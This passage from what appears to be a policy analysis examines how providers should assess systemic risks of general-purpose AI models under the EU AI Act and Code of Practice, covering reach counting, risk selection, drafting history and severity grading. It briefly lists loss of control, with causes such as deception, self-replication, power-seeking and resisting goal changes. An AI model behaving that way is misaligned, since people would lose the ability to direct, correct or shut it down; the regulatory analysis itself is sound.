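The General Court was interpreting the DSA, so its answer does not settle what Article 3(65) of the AI Act means. It is still the best judicial guidance available, and parts of it match the AI Act's text. Article 3(65) also refers to effects on "society as a whole", and recital 110 says that systemic risk increases with a model's reach. A provider would probably fail if it adapted Amazon's argument and claimed that its model poses no systemic risk because it is independent of other companies' models.

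However, the DSA has no counterpart to the AI Act's value-chain condition, and a value chain is a set of connections. A provider could therefore make a stronger version of Amazon's argument by claiming that nobody builds products on its model, so nothing can spread. That claim would be hard to support factually, since most commercial models are sold for others to build on.

The connections also differ from those between Bank A and Bank B. A recruitment tool and a credit-scoring service may have no dealings with each other, but if both run on the same model, they can make the same mistake on the same day. They are more like the banks that hold similar property loans than banks linked by a chain of unpaid debts. The comparison with finance is useful because it prompts an assessor to ask which services depend on the model and would fail together.

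The platform meaning has its own weakness when applied to AI. The people at risk on a marketplace are mostly its users, so the number of users roughly indicates how many people could be harmed. With an AI model, the two groups can be almost entirely separate, since a user who gets help with a pathogen could harm people who have never used the model. The phrase "a significant part of the population" makes sense for the AI Act only if it refers to the people a risk could harm, whether or not they are users.

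An assessor also should not use the 10% figure as a minimum, because it comes from a recital about the size of platforms. A 10% minimum would exclude one of the few examples of scale that the AI Act gives. Recital 110 of the Act mentions chain reactions that affect an entire city, and a city of a million people holds only about 0.2% of the EU's population.

The ruling therefore supports three modest conclusions about the AI Act: a risk can be systemic without spreading from one company to another, the number of people who could be harmed matters (though the ruling sets no threshold), and a risk can be systemic even if it has not yet caused harm.

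### Annex XIII and the 10,000 businesses

The DSA uses a single number partly for convenience. The Commission considered "qualitative" criteria that would account for each platform's social and economic effects, but expected them to cause legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. Amazon argued for such criteria, but the General Court sided with the Commission.

The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act to decide whether to designate a model as having systemic risk, and two of them concern reach. Under point (f), the Commission considers whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach. It must presume so once the provider has offered the model to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Under point (g), it considers the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

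The presumption in point (f) settles only one of the criteria the Commission weighs when deciding whether a model is systemic. Training compute above 10^25 operations has a stronger effect because it creates a presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.

The presumption's threshold of 10,000 business users is also an uneven measure of how many people a model affects. If 10,000 translators and shopkeepers register for a model and each uses it to serve 20 customers, the model affects 200,000 customers and meets the threshold. A model used by only 50 businesses, all of them banks with 2 million customers each, affects up to 100 million customers but does not meet the threshold.

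The number of registered business users is also an imperfect measure of reach. The Annex counts businesses to which the provider has made the model available, so a firm that signed up and never sent a request seems to count as much as one that uses the model all day. Only registered users count, and someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers may not have to register with anyone. A popular open model could therefore have a large reach but few registered business users. The Commission can still consider these facts under point (f)'s general wording, but it cannot rely on the presumption when a model has too few registered business users.

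For these reasons, the figure is of limited use as a measure of reach. A provider with 10,000 business users should expect the regulator to regard its market impact as high, but one with fewer may still have a wide reach.

### Counting the people who use a model

Annex XIII does not explain how to count end-users. A provider cannot simply look up the number, because people may use a model through the provider's own app, a cloud service or another company's product. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to count end-users. Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and its proposals do not represent the Commission's position.

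Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a given model, meaning that they give it input and it responds. Typing a question into a chatbot or uploading a company's documents for analysis counts, but reading an article that a model wrote or having a spam filter sort your email does not. They exclude this indirect exposure because nearly every internet user comes across the output of the major models, so counting it would no longer distinguish one model from another.

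Their reason is sound if the aim is to decide which models to regulate. It works less well for judging harm, because someone rejected for a job because of a biased model usually has no direct contact with it. A provider could therefore report a modest reach under the Joint Research Centre method while its model affected far more people. The EU's General Court has accepted a broader count for platforms. In September 2025, it rejected Zalando's challenge to its designation as a very large platform and accepted a figure of over 83 million people exposed to the service, according to eucrim's *GC*.

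For a website or app that requires registration, Röttger and colleagues would count the registered users who send a specific model more than a set number of requests in a given period, such as a month. Where users don't have to register, the company running the website or app would count internet addresses. This is slightly less accurate, since one person may connect from home, from work and through a service that disguises the address.

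Many companies use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. For this kind of access, Röttger and colleagues would count the account holders who send more than the chosen number of requests. They prefer this to counting requests because a single account may send millions. They also prefer it to counting access keys because one account holder can create many keys, and the keys are not tied to a particular model.

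Counting API accounts can greatly understate how many people use a model. If a start-up runs a homework app for 3 million pupils through one API account, the company that sells access to the model sees one user. Röttger and colleagues propose that the start-up also report its 3 million users, which brings the total to 3,000,001. The extra one is a harmless double count. Someone who uses the same model through two apps would also be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect such errors to be negligible overall.

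They reject two easier methods. Public signs of popularity, such as downloads, search volume and news mentions, do not show how many people in the EU used a model last month. Surveys fail because the Act regulates models, and most people know which product they use but not which model runs inside it. Someone may know that they use ChatGPT, for example, but not which version of GPT-4o produced the answer.

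Only the companies that give people access to a model have the necessary records, so the proposal relies on them to report. Röttger and colleagues call these companies "providers", even if they did not develop the model. The AI Act gives "provider" a different legal meaning, so "host" is a safer word. Amazon, for instance, is a host when it sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud service.

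### Where to set the thresholds

Röttger and colleagues propose two thresholds and leave the exact figures open. Hosts above a *reporting threshold* would have to send monthly figures to the regulator. This threshold would be based on how many people use any of a host's general-purpose models. It would probably be in the thousands, which they expect would cover hundreds of hosts. Small hosts should be able to tell that they are exempt without analysis.

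A *trigger threshold* would apply to each model. The regulator would add up the figures from all the model's hosts and treat reach as relevant to systemic risk if the total met the threshold. Röttger and colleagues suggest a threshold in the millions. They expect a few models to have many millions of users and many others to have few, so a threshold of that size should capture only the most popular models.

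Nobody could choose good figures for these thresholds in advance, because there is little public information on how many people use each model, especially in the EU. The proposal is to start collecting reports several months before fixing the thresholds. The regulator could then set the reporting threshold to cover, for example, 90% of all users or the 100 largest hosts. A host that passed the threshold would keep reporting until it could show that its numbers had fallen below the threshold again.

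The minimum number of requests also needs calibration. Röttger and colleagues want it to be higher than one, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Suppose 10 million people use a model in a month and 6 million of them send no more than three requests. If the rule counts only people who send more than three, the model's reach is 4 million, which might be below the trigger. That rule would leave out someone who asks three questions in the week before an election, though that use may matter more than thirty questions about cooking.

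The scheme's main weakness is legal, because most of its data would come from hosts, while the AI Act's systemic-risk duties fall on model developers. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the regulator to demand such reports. Until this is settled, a developer can count the users of its own apps and API accounts fairly well, but it relies on other companies' goodwill for the rest. An assessor should therefore treat the developer's own count as a minimum.

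### Milder harms that are already happening

Röttger and colleagues focus on harms that require no misuse and occur only because many people use the same model. They have in mind chat assistants that influence what people read and how they think about it. One biased answer has little effect, but small effects can add up across millions of conversations. Their examples include a model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, one that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, one that favours American cultural norms, and one that misleads people about climate change.

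They compare harms from reach with the dangers of frontier capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In their view, "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", so harms from reach are probably less severe. But these harms are "almost certainly materialising right now" because people already use the models very widely. Experts disagree about both the probability and the exact severity of the frontier dangers.

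The comparison is useful because Article 3(2) defines risk by both probability and severity. An assessor who looked only for the worst possible outcome would ignore the harms most likely to occur. But both parts of the claim need qualifying.

"Almost certainly" is convincing for the early steps of the argument, because models do give biased answers and very many people read them. Röttger and colleagues do not measure the later steps, in which readers change their minds and society changes as a result. To grade this harm, a provider would need evidence on how much the answers persuade readers, as well as a count of users.

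"Milder" describes gradual bias better than it describes other harms that come from reach. If the coding model from the earlier example put a security flaw into thousands of firms' accounting software, an attacker who found the flaw could break into all of those firms in one night. The model would not have to be especially advanced, and the damage would come mainly from the number of firms relying on it. Röttger and colleagues do not consider this kind of shared failure, but an assessor has no reason to leave it out.

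Their argument that a model can cause harm through reach without being near the frontier also conflicts with the "specific" requirement of Article 3(65). But their proposal concerns which models the systemic-risk rules should cover. In the assessment itself, reach has a narrower role. Once a provider has found a risk that a frontier capability makes worse, the number of users helps it judge how much worse.

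Röttger and colleagues also list disadvantages of giving reach more weight. More companies would have to comply, and attention might move away from the gravest dangers. Some governments regard bias as a political question and might resist. The regulator would need experts on social effects as well as on weapons and cybersecurity. Röttger and colleagues do not weigh these disadvantages against the benefits.

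### Multiplying users by a rate of error

A measure of reach can reveal a difference between two models that slant their answers equally often. Suppose each model slants 1% of its answers about elections, always in favour of the same party, and each EU user asks 10 such questions a month. Multiplying the number of users by 10 and then by 1% gives the number of slanted answers a month, so the model with more users gives more of them.

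A model with 50,000 users would give 50,000 × 10 × 0.01, or 5,000, slanted answers a month, and one with 100 million users would give 10 million. If slanted answers occur at random, each user has a 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, chance of seeing at least one that month. About 4,800 people would see one from the small model and 9.6 million from the large one, and the larger figure is roughly 2% of the EU's population.

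Both models would get the same score in a laboratory test, and individual users would notice no difference between them. The 2,000-fold gap comes entirely from reach. Reach also affects how the provider should respond. Removing the slant from the small model altogether would prevent 5,000 slanted answers a month, while halving it in the large model would prevent 5 million.

Reach also multiplies uncertainty. If a tester asks a model 1,000 election questions and finds 10 slanted answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That range means between 2,500 and 9,000 slanted answers a month for the small model, and between 5 million and 18 million for the large one. The provider of a very popular model therefore has good reason to pay for a bigger test.

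The total still counts answers, not harm. If one slanted answer in 1,000 changed a vote, the small model would change 5 votes a month and the large one 10,000, but that rate is invented, and the calculation doesn't help find the real one. The direction of the slant matters too. If half of the 10 million answers favoured one party and half favoured its rival, much of the effect on the result would cancel out, although the total would be the same. Where users live also matters, because 50,000 users might decide a close election if they all lived in one small member state but would have little influence on any election if they were spread across the EU.

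The largest omission is where people use the model. Röttger and colleagues explicitly leave out critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance, because they chose to measure the number of users. They also assume that nobody can see what users ask, so their method treats questions about recipes and drug doses alike. The table applies the same rates as before, 10 questions a month and 1% bad answers, to four hypothetical cases.

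| Where people use the model | Direct users | Bad answers a month | Who could suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chatbot | 50,000 | 5,000 | About 4,800 users who see a slanted answer |
| Large chatbot | 100 million | 10 million | About 9.6 million users who see a slanted answer |
| Prescribing tool for hospital doctors | 50,000 | 5,000 | Up to 5,000 patients, none of whom use the model |
| Control room of a regional power grid | 20 | 2 | Up to 3 million people who lose electricity |

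The small chatbot and the hospital tool have the same reach and produce the same number of bad answers, but a wrong dose is far more serious than a slanted remark about a politician. The control room has so few users that it would fall below any sensible reporting threshold, but one of its two monthly errors could do more damage in an afternoon than the small chatbot does in a year. Whether it does depends on factors the count leaves out, such as whether an engineer checks the answer before acting on it.

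An assessor can correct for some of this by finding out how many users are in each member state, how many work in critical sectors, and how many other people depend on what those users do with the answers. Developers often lack this information. If the hospital group and the grid operator each reach the model through a single API account, the developer's records may show two users.

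## Choosing which risks to assess

A provider must decide which risks to look for before it can estimate how many people they might harm. Measure 2.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires the provider to search for systemic risks that its own model may pose and to include four risks that the Code specifies in advance. Omissions at this stage matter because the later steps (scenarios, model tests, estimates and the decision on acceptability) cover only the risks that the provider has identified.

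### Searching for candidates

The provider first lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. Appendix 1.1 sorts them by the five interests that Article 3(65) protects. To identify these risks, the provider uses general research (such as literature reviews and incident databases), what it knows about its own and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel. It also considers near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but did not.

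Appendix 1.1 adds examples that signatories "will draw upon". Some of them, such as major accidents and failures of critical infrastructure, could produce a death toll. A death count would miss most or all of the harm in others:

- loss of privacy and misuse of personal data;
- discrimination;
- limits on freedom of expression and information;
- damage to democratic processes;
- concentration of power;
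- damage to economic security;
- hateful or false content, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images shared without consent;
- harm to the environment and to non-human welfare.

Each of these subject headings covers harms of very different sizes. "Privacy" could mean one leaked home address or a tool that identifies every anonymous critic of a government. The provider has to turn the heading into a concrete risk before examining it.

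It then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate. "Nature" covers the three conditions of the legal definition, plus contributing features such as speed and reversibility. A "source" is a factor that could give rise to the risk, alone or with others, and Appendix 1.3 lists 37 of them. Fourteen are capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or controlling physical systems. Ten are propensities, meaning things a model tends to do, such as discriminating, hallucinating or resisting changes to its goals. The other 13 concern the model's circumstances, including its access to tools, its number of users and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said they had never seen such good lists of potentially dangerous capabilities and propensities.

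The sources are most useful when considered together. A model that can use software tools, tends to ignore legal duties, and is connected to the payment systems of thousands of firms could plausibly lead to large-scale fraud. The ability to use tools does not make a model dangerous on its own, so an assessor who only ticks off the 37 items one by one could miss the combined risk.

Two other provisions of the Code broaden the range of risks that providers should consider. "Model" generally includes the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, so a provider cannot drop a risk just because the public version refuses dangerous requests. Signatories also accept that they should extrapolate current adoption rates and research trends when they identify risks. For example, if a model has 2 million users and that number doubles every three months, the provider should consider the risk with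 32 million users in a year.

At the end of the search, the provider keeps the candidate risks that are systemic. The Code has no scoring rule for this step, so the decision depends on how the provider reads the legal definition and how well it can support that reading with evidence.

### The four specified risks

Whatever the search finds, the provider must add the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4. Samwald and colleagues describe them as follows:

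- **CBRN:** "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". This includes making such weapons or materials much easier for malicious actors to develop, obtain or use, or greatly increasing their potential impact.
- **Loss of control:** "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking, and models that create or improve other models by themselves.
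- **Cyber offence:** "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". Finding vulnerabilities automatically and scaling up attacks are among the examples.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the targets are whole populations or a few people with important decisions to make. The means are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly over several exchanges and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

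The Code already classifies these four types of risk as systemic, so the provider doesn't have to decide that. It still has to find out how serious each one is for its own model. Scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, so a model that is poor at biology may need a shorter analysis than one that outperforms specialists.

None of the descriptions specifies an amount of harm, such as a number of deaths, victims or euros, although "large-scale" and "significantly" indicate size. Three concern harm that a model would enable, and loss of control concerns an ability that humans would lose. A model that nobody can shut down would fit the wording on loss of control even if it had done no serious harm so far. Manipulation could also qualify even if it deceived only a few ministers or central bankers.

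### How the list changed during drafting

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six required risks. These were early versions of today's four, plus large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI development unpredictably. Signatories could also identify others, such as large-scale privacy violations. The drafters asked for advice on how to handle AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

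The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reduced the six risks to five by moving automated research into a category called "loss of human oversight". Discrimination stayed, but only where it was illegal and came from the model's own propensities rather than deliberate misuse. Signatories had to consider a further group of risks, which now included privacy, abuse material and intimate images.

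In this draft the chairs published their criteria for selecting risks. Besides the legal definition and features such as speed, they considered whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. These practical tests favour risks with established evaluations, whether or not those risks are the most severe. The AI Office noted that the list might belong in its own guidelines, since "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for companies that do not sign the Code. The list stayed in the Code, so it does not bind non-signatories directly.

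In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) moved discrimination from the required list to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", which also included privacy, democratic processes and abuse material. Signatories had to select a risk from the appendix only if they could reasonably foresee that the model would pose it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The drafters called the risks they had moved serious but thought that other laws, or other parts of the AI Act, dealt with them better.

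The final text of July 2025 kept the four risks, but every signatory must now also compile candidate risks from all five types and examine them.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required separately | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | A possible cause of loss of control |
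| Discrimination | Required | Required if illegal and unintended | Optional | Must examine as a candidate |
| Privacy | Optional | Must consider | Optional | Must examine as a candidate |
| Abuse material and intimate images | Open question | Must consider | Optional | Must examine as a candidate |

The final text also added concentration of power and public mental health to the examples, and "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the capabilities that can be a source of risk. An assessor therefore has more support than under the third draft for keeping a risk to fundamental rights in the assessment.

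In the third draft, manipulation had to cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm on a large scale", and loss of control referred to "large-scale safety or security threats". The final descriptions of these two risks dropped both phrases, so a provider can no longer exclude either risk by arguing that the damage would be too small. The size of the damage still matters when the provider estimates the risk.

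### The dispute over fundamental rights

Article 3(65) of the Act lists fundamental rights alongside public health and safety. The Code's final list of four risks mentions fundamental rights only at the end of the entry on manipulation, as something that manipulative capabilities could undermine. Critics regard this as a gap between the Act and the Code. Most of their published arguments concern the Code's third draft, and the final text addresses some of them.

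In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital-rights group CDT objected to testing twice for the same thing, since a model must first qualify as having systemic risk and each risk must then be shown to come from the model's high-impact capabilities. CDT wanted providers to consider the scale of a model's impact as well as its new abilities. The 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other signatories of *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) agreed, citing a letter in which lawmakers who had negotiated the Act said that the systemic risks of these models need no further narrowing by severity.

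The lawmakers' letter is good evidence of what some negotiators intended, but it is hard to reconcile with the text. Article 3(65) applies the word "specific" to the risk itself, so a provider must still apply that test even if its model has already qualified. The chairs take the same view in their statement, which is also published on Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website run by one of the vice-chairs.

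CDT made a better argument, which accepts the chairs' test. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against it. If prejudice increases with scale, some discrimination is specific to advanced models even on the narrow reading. Hacker and colleagues found that the wider evidence on bias and model size is mixed, so a provider has to test its own model before ruling discrimination out. The evidence does not prove that discrimination belongs on a list that applies to every frontier model.

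The drafters' claim that other laws cover these risks better is weak, because those laws mostly bind someone other than the model's developer. Suppose a model is biased against a regional dialect. A company that uses it to build an ordinary writing assistant may have no duty to assess effects on rights, because the assistant is not a high-risk system. A company that uses it to build recruitment software must manage risks to rights, but CDT notes that this duty covers only risks the company can reasonably reduce through its own system's design or by providing technical information. The company may be unable to correct a bias inside the model.

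CDT found similar limits in the other laws that the drafters named. How the General Data Protection Regulation applies to AI models often has to be settled case by case. The DSA's risk assessments cover only very large platforms and search engines. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies as "gatekeepers", requires no assessment of fundamental rights. ChatGPT's designation under the DSA in August 2026 narrows the gap for OpenAI, but a developer that sells its model only to other businesses may still fall outside that law.

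Both sides also appeal to international practice. The Code says that its four risks take international approaches into account. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, the chairs also defended the short list as easy to comply with because it followed a safety framework that many companies already used. The letter's signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks the chairs had cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. They also quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, which counts biased outputs and privacy violations among the "well established" harms of general-purpose AI. Recital 110 includes bias and privacy in its summary of international approaches. International practice therefore supports including the four risks but gives little reason to leave out the others.

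Not everyone in industry welcomed the shorter list either. Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, objected in its comment *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while reducing transparency requirements. It found this combination worrying for smaller organisations.

The best defence of the final Code is that Measure 2.1 also provides for risks beyond the four on the fixed list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the chapter as requiring providers to assess the four listed risks in every case and expecting them to identify other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. This answers the complaint that providers could treat rights as optional. It also makes the short list easier to justify, because a fixed list should contain risks worth checking in every frontier model, while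 the evidence on discrimination varies from model to model.

However, the "specific" test does not fully explain the choice of these four risks. The list includes manipulation, even though older models can also persuade and deceive people, but leaves out discrimination. The chairs evidently considered priorities as well as the legal definition, so a risk's absence from Appendix 1.4 does not show that it is minor or that it fails the test.

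The two routes still differ in practice. A provider must analyse cyber offence, but it can end the analysis of discrimination by deciding that the risk is not systemic. CDT warned that outside assessors would not catch a bad decision, because under the third draft they would examine only the risks the provider had identified. The final text has the same weakness because it requires model evaluations, including independent ones, as part of analysing risks already on the list. The AI Office is therefore the main check on what a provider leaves out.

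### Stopping at four, or listing everything

The simplest mistake is to assess only the four specified risks. Measure 2.1 also requires a search for other systemic risks, so a provider that skips the search has carried out only half of the measure. Short descriptions of the Code encourage this mistake because the four risks are easier to remember than the search.

An assessment that covers only harmful manipulation could miss the slanted election answers from the earlier example. Harmful manipulation involves "strategic distortion" and targeting, and a slant that a model picked up by accident from its training data may be neither strategic nor targeted. The provider could thoroughly test whether the model can plan a propaganda campaign, find little risk, and never measure the slant that millions of users see. The wider search should find the slant, because Appendix 1.1 mentions democratic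 processes and false content, and Appendix 1.3 mentions bias and the tendency to produce misinformation.

Another provider might copy every example from Appendix 1.1 into its report and state that it considered them all. The AI Office would learn almost nothing from this, though it looks more careful. If the provider then drops everything except the four, nobody can tell whether it compared the model with older ones, relied on a narrow reading of "Union market", or did no work.

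A provider that keeps every candidate risk would probably test all of them superficially, including the most dangerous. The Code, as reproduced by Zacherl, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. At that pace, one team testing risks in turn would need 80 business days for four risks and 400 for 20.

A short record of reasons avoids both mistakes. The table shows an example of such a record for an invented model, compared with a model from a year earlier. The example assumes that the first three risks also meet the conditions on market impact and spread.

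| Candidate risk | Result of the comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Help with making a pathogen | Not needed at this stage | Keep, because Appendix 1.4 requires it |
| Identifying people who post anonymously | Correct for 60 of 100 authors, up from 10 | Keep, as a risk to privacy |
| Slanted answers about elections | Equally frequent, but 12 readers in 100 change their minds, up from 4 | Keep, as a risk to democratic processes |
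| Wrongly rejecting job applicants | Same error rate, used in the same way | Leave out, but reconsider if employers let the model decide alone |

The last row is the most important for a regulator because it includes a reason that someone else can check and a change that would reopen the question. The AI Office could still disagree, for instance because the older model was a poor comparison, but it would know exactly what to challenge.

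Signatories should expect to show this reasoning in their report to the AI Office, because the Code's glossary defines identifying risks as part of the assessment.

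## Grading harm that a death count does not capture

A provider may identify harms that have no common unit, such as help with a pathogen, the unmasking of anonymous authors and slanted answers about elections. It still has to rank them, because the Code makes the depth of each analysis proportionate to the risk. Neither the Act nor the Code includes a scale for grading severity, but an assessor can borrow criteria from the Code's description of systemic risk, the DSA, academic work and the UN's principles for business.

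### Four sets of criteria

In Appendix 1.2.2 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues list six "contributing characteristics" of a systemic risk:

- **Capability-dependent:** the risk increases with the model's capabilities, or may appear only at the frontier.
- **Reach-dependent:** the risk increases with the model's reach.
- **High velocity:** the harm can happen fast, possibly before anyone can limit it.
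- **Compounding or cascading:** the risk can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- **Difficult or impossible to reverse:** the harm is permanent, or repairing it would take extraordinary effort, resources or time.
- **Asymmetric impact:** a few actors or events can cause harm out of proportion to their number.

Samwald and colleagues wrote this list to help providers identify systemic risks, and only some of its items, such as reversibility, directly describe how bad a harm would be. Dependence on capability has more to do with where a risk comes from. Asymmetric impact also affects probability, since someone is more likely to attempt an attack that needs only one person. An assessor who counted how many of the six items apply would therefore mix severity with other things, such as probability.

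Recital 79 of the DSA, in the adopted text from the Council of the EU, is closer to a severity test. Under it, platforms should consider the severity and probability of each systemic risk. They could, for example, assess whether the harm might affect many people, whether it might be irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation. These factors are suggestions, and the recital sets no levels for them.

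The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard from 2011, set out three criteria for judging how severely a company's activities affect people. "Scale" means how grave the effect is, "scope" means how many people it affects, and "irremediable character" means any limits on restoring victims to a position at least as good as before.

Hacker and colleagues derived four dimensions from definitions of systemic risk in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. These are the scale and scope of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, harm that may be irreversible, and complexity, which lets effects cascade in ways nobody can fully predict.

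| Question for the assessor | The Code, Appendix 1.2.2 | DSA, recital 79 | UN Guiding Principles | Hacker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people could it harm? | Reach-dependent (counts use of the model) | Large number of persons | Scope | Scale and scope |
| How grave is it for each person? | – | – | Scale | – |
| Can anyone undo it? | Difficult or impossible to reverse | Irreversibility; difficulty of restoring the earlier situation | Irremediable character | Irreversibility |
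| Does it set off other harms? | Compounding or cascading | – | – | Complexity |
| Is it worse for society than the sum of individual harms? | – | – | – | Collective harm |
| How fast does it happen? | High velocity | – | – | – |
| Can a few actors cause it? | Asymmetric impact | – | – | – |
| Does it grow with capability? | Capability-dependent | – | – | – |

All four sets include reversibility, so an assessor who leaves it out will struggle to defend the result. Only the UN criteria treat gravity, meaning what the harm does to one person, as a separate criterion. Without it, a million people receiving a rude answer would rank as a worse harm than a thousand losing their homes. The word "scale" can also confuse readers, because it means gravity in the UN principles and size in most writing about AI.

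A workable list would have number, gravity and reversibility as its core criteria, and add speed, cascading and collective harm where they apply. Capability and reach are more useful for applying the legal definition and estimating probability than for grading severity.

### Applying the criteria to the five protected interests

Counts work best for **public health**, if they include illness as well as death. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice about storing food makes 20,000 people sick for two days, while its bad advice about a common medicine leaves 300 people with permanent kidney damage. Nobody dies in either case. The food advice is far worse by number of patients, but the medicine advice is worse by both gravity and reversibility, and most doctors would probably consider it the more severe harm. Harm to mental health is harder to count because many people in distress never see a doctor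 and so do not appear in any record.

Harm to **safety** is naturally measured by counting injuries and grouping them by severity. How quickly the injuries happen also matters. If a model that controls factory robots injures 40 workers over a year, the provider has time to notice the pattern and correct it, but if it injures all 40 in one shift, the harm is done before anyone can react.

For **public security**, a useful measure of attacks on infrastructure is hours of lost service multiplied by the number of people affected, but it can give the same score to outages that differ greatly in severity. A power cut that affects 3 million people for 6 hours and one that affects 18,000 people for 1,000 hours both come to 18 million person-hours. The shorter one is mostly a nuisance, unless it stops hospitals or water pumps, in which case the cascading criterion applies. The longer one leaves a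 town without power for six weeks, and some residents and businesses may never return.

Counts are much less reliable for **fundamental rights**. The usual measure of lost privacy is the number of records exposed, but a leak of a million email addresses may do less harm than a leak of 500 addresses of women hiding from violent partners. The two leaks differ in gravity, and also in reversibility, because an email address is much easier to replace than a home. The same applies to the model that identifies anonymous authors, since a critic of an authoritarian government cannot become anonymous again once identified.

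Speech that people suppress out of fear leaves even less to count, because regulators can see the posts that a platform removed but not the ones that people decided not to write. Figures for visible moderation can also be misleading. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), a review by a civil-society organisation in The Hague, describes how X measured the accuracy of a label that restricts a post's reach. Users appealed about 2% of the labels, and X reversed 1% of those and concluded that the label was about 99% accurate. For every 10,000 labelled posts, that means about 200 appeals and 2 reversals. The other 9,800 labels may have been correct, or the users may have given up on appealing.

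Appeal figures are more informative where many users appeal. According to ECNL, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users complained about in the first half of 2025, or 51%. This is good evidence that wrong removals are common among disputed cases, but it does not show how many people now avoid a subject.

For **society as a whole**, the collective criterion matters most. Counting slanted answers or even changed votes can miss the larger harm, which is that people stop trusting election results. An election won by a million votes may remain credible after 10,000 votes are changed, but it may lose its legitimacy if a third of voters believe a machine decided it, even if no vote changed. Surveys can measure that belief, but they cannot easily show how much of it a particular model caused. Hacker and colleagues describe a similar harm from false statements. A wrong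 birthday is a local problem, but many plausible falsehoods can weaken trust in information generally, including evidence in court, and later corrections do not restore it.

The Code also lists environmental damage, which can be measured in energy use, water use and emissions rather than deaths or money. Hacker and colleagues regard this damage as systemic because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and because carbon stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Assessors would have difficulty attributing the damage to a particular model, since each one adds only a small part of the total.

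### Published scales for fundamental rights

Lawyers have worked on grading harm to rights for longer than AI developers have. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) builds on a distinction in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) between violating a right and interfering with it. Whether a right has been violated is usually a yes-or-no legal conclusion, while interference is a matter of degree and depends on context, including social norms and how the people affected perceive it. An assessor should therefore grade the interference and leave courts to decide whether the right was violated.

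Sekwenz and colleagues turned this into a decision tree for platforms under the DSA. The assessor considers one part of the platform, one group of people and one right at a time. If there is an interference with that right, the assessor applies the tests in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, asking whether the law provides for it, whether it has a legitimate aim, and whether it is proportionate. These questions suit a platform that deletes posts, where free speech may have to give way to another right. They are less useful for a model that undresses people in photos, because there is no legitimate aim to weigh.

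The assessor then grades the interference on four scales. Severity runs from trivial to "essence affected", meaning that nothing meaningful remains of the right. Scope runs from almost nobody to everyone, duration from a moment to forever, and reversibility from fully reversible to irreversible. Separate questions cover the effect on people's well-being, their financial losses, and whether either can be reversed. The assessor also records the strength of the evidence separately from the grade, which is sensible because a "serious" grade based on one newspaper article should not look the same as one based on a large study.

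Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, and *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out key elements for a template. A school or a public authority knows which people its system affects and can consult them. The provider of a general-purpose model has to consider the same rights across thousands of uses, so it can use the same questions but will often have to answer them with ranges.

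Some methods produce numbers. FRIAct, from *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, starts with a questionnaire about a system's purpose, its design and the people it affects, which yields a risk indicator. The assessor then uses a matrix to link possible impacts to specific rights and give them numerical values. The results are easy to compare and report, but their precision depends on the judgements that went into the matrix.

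### The Grok images

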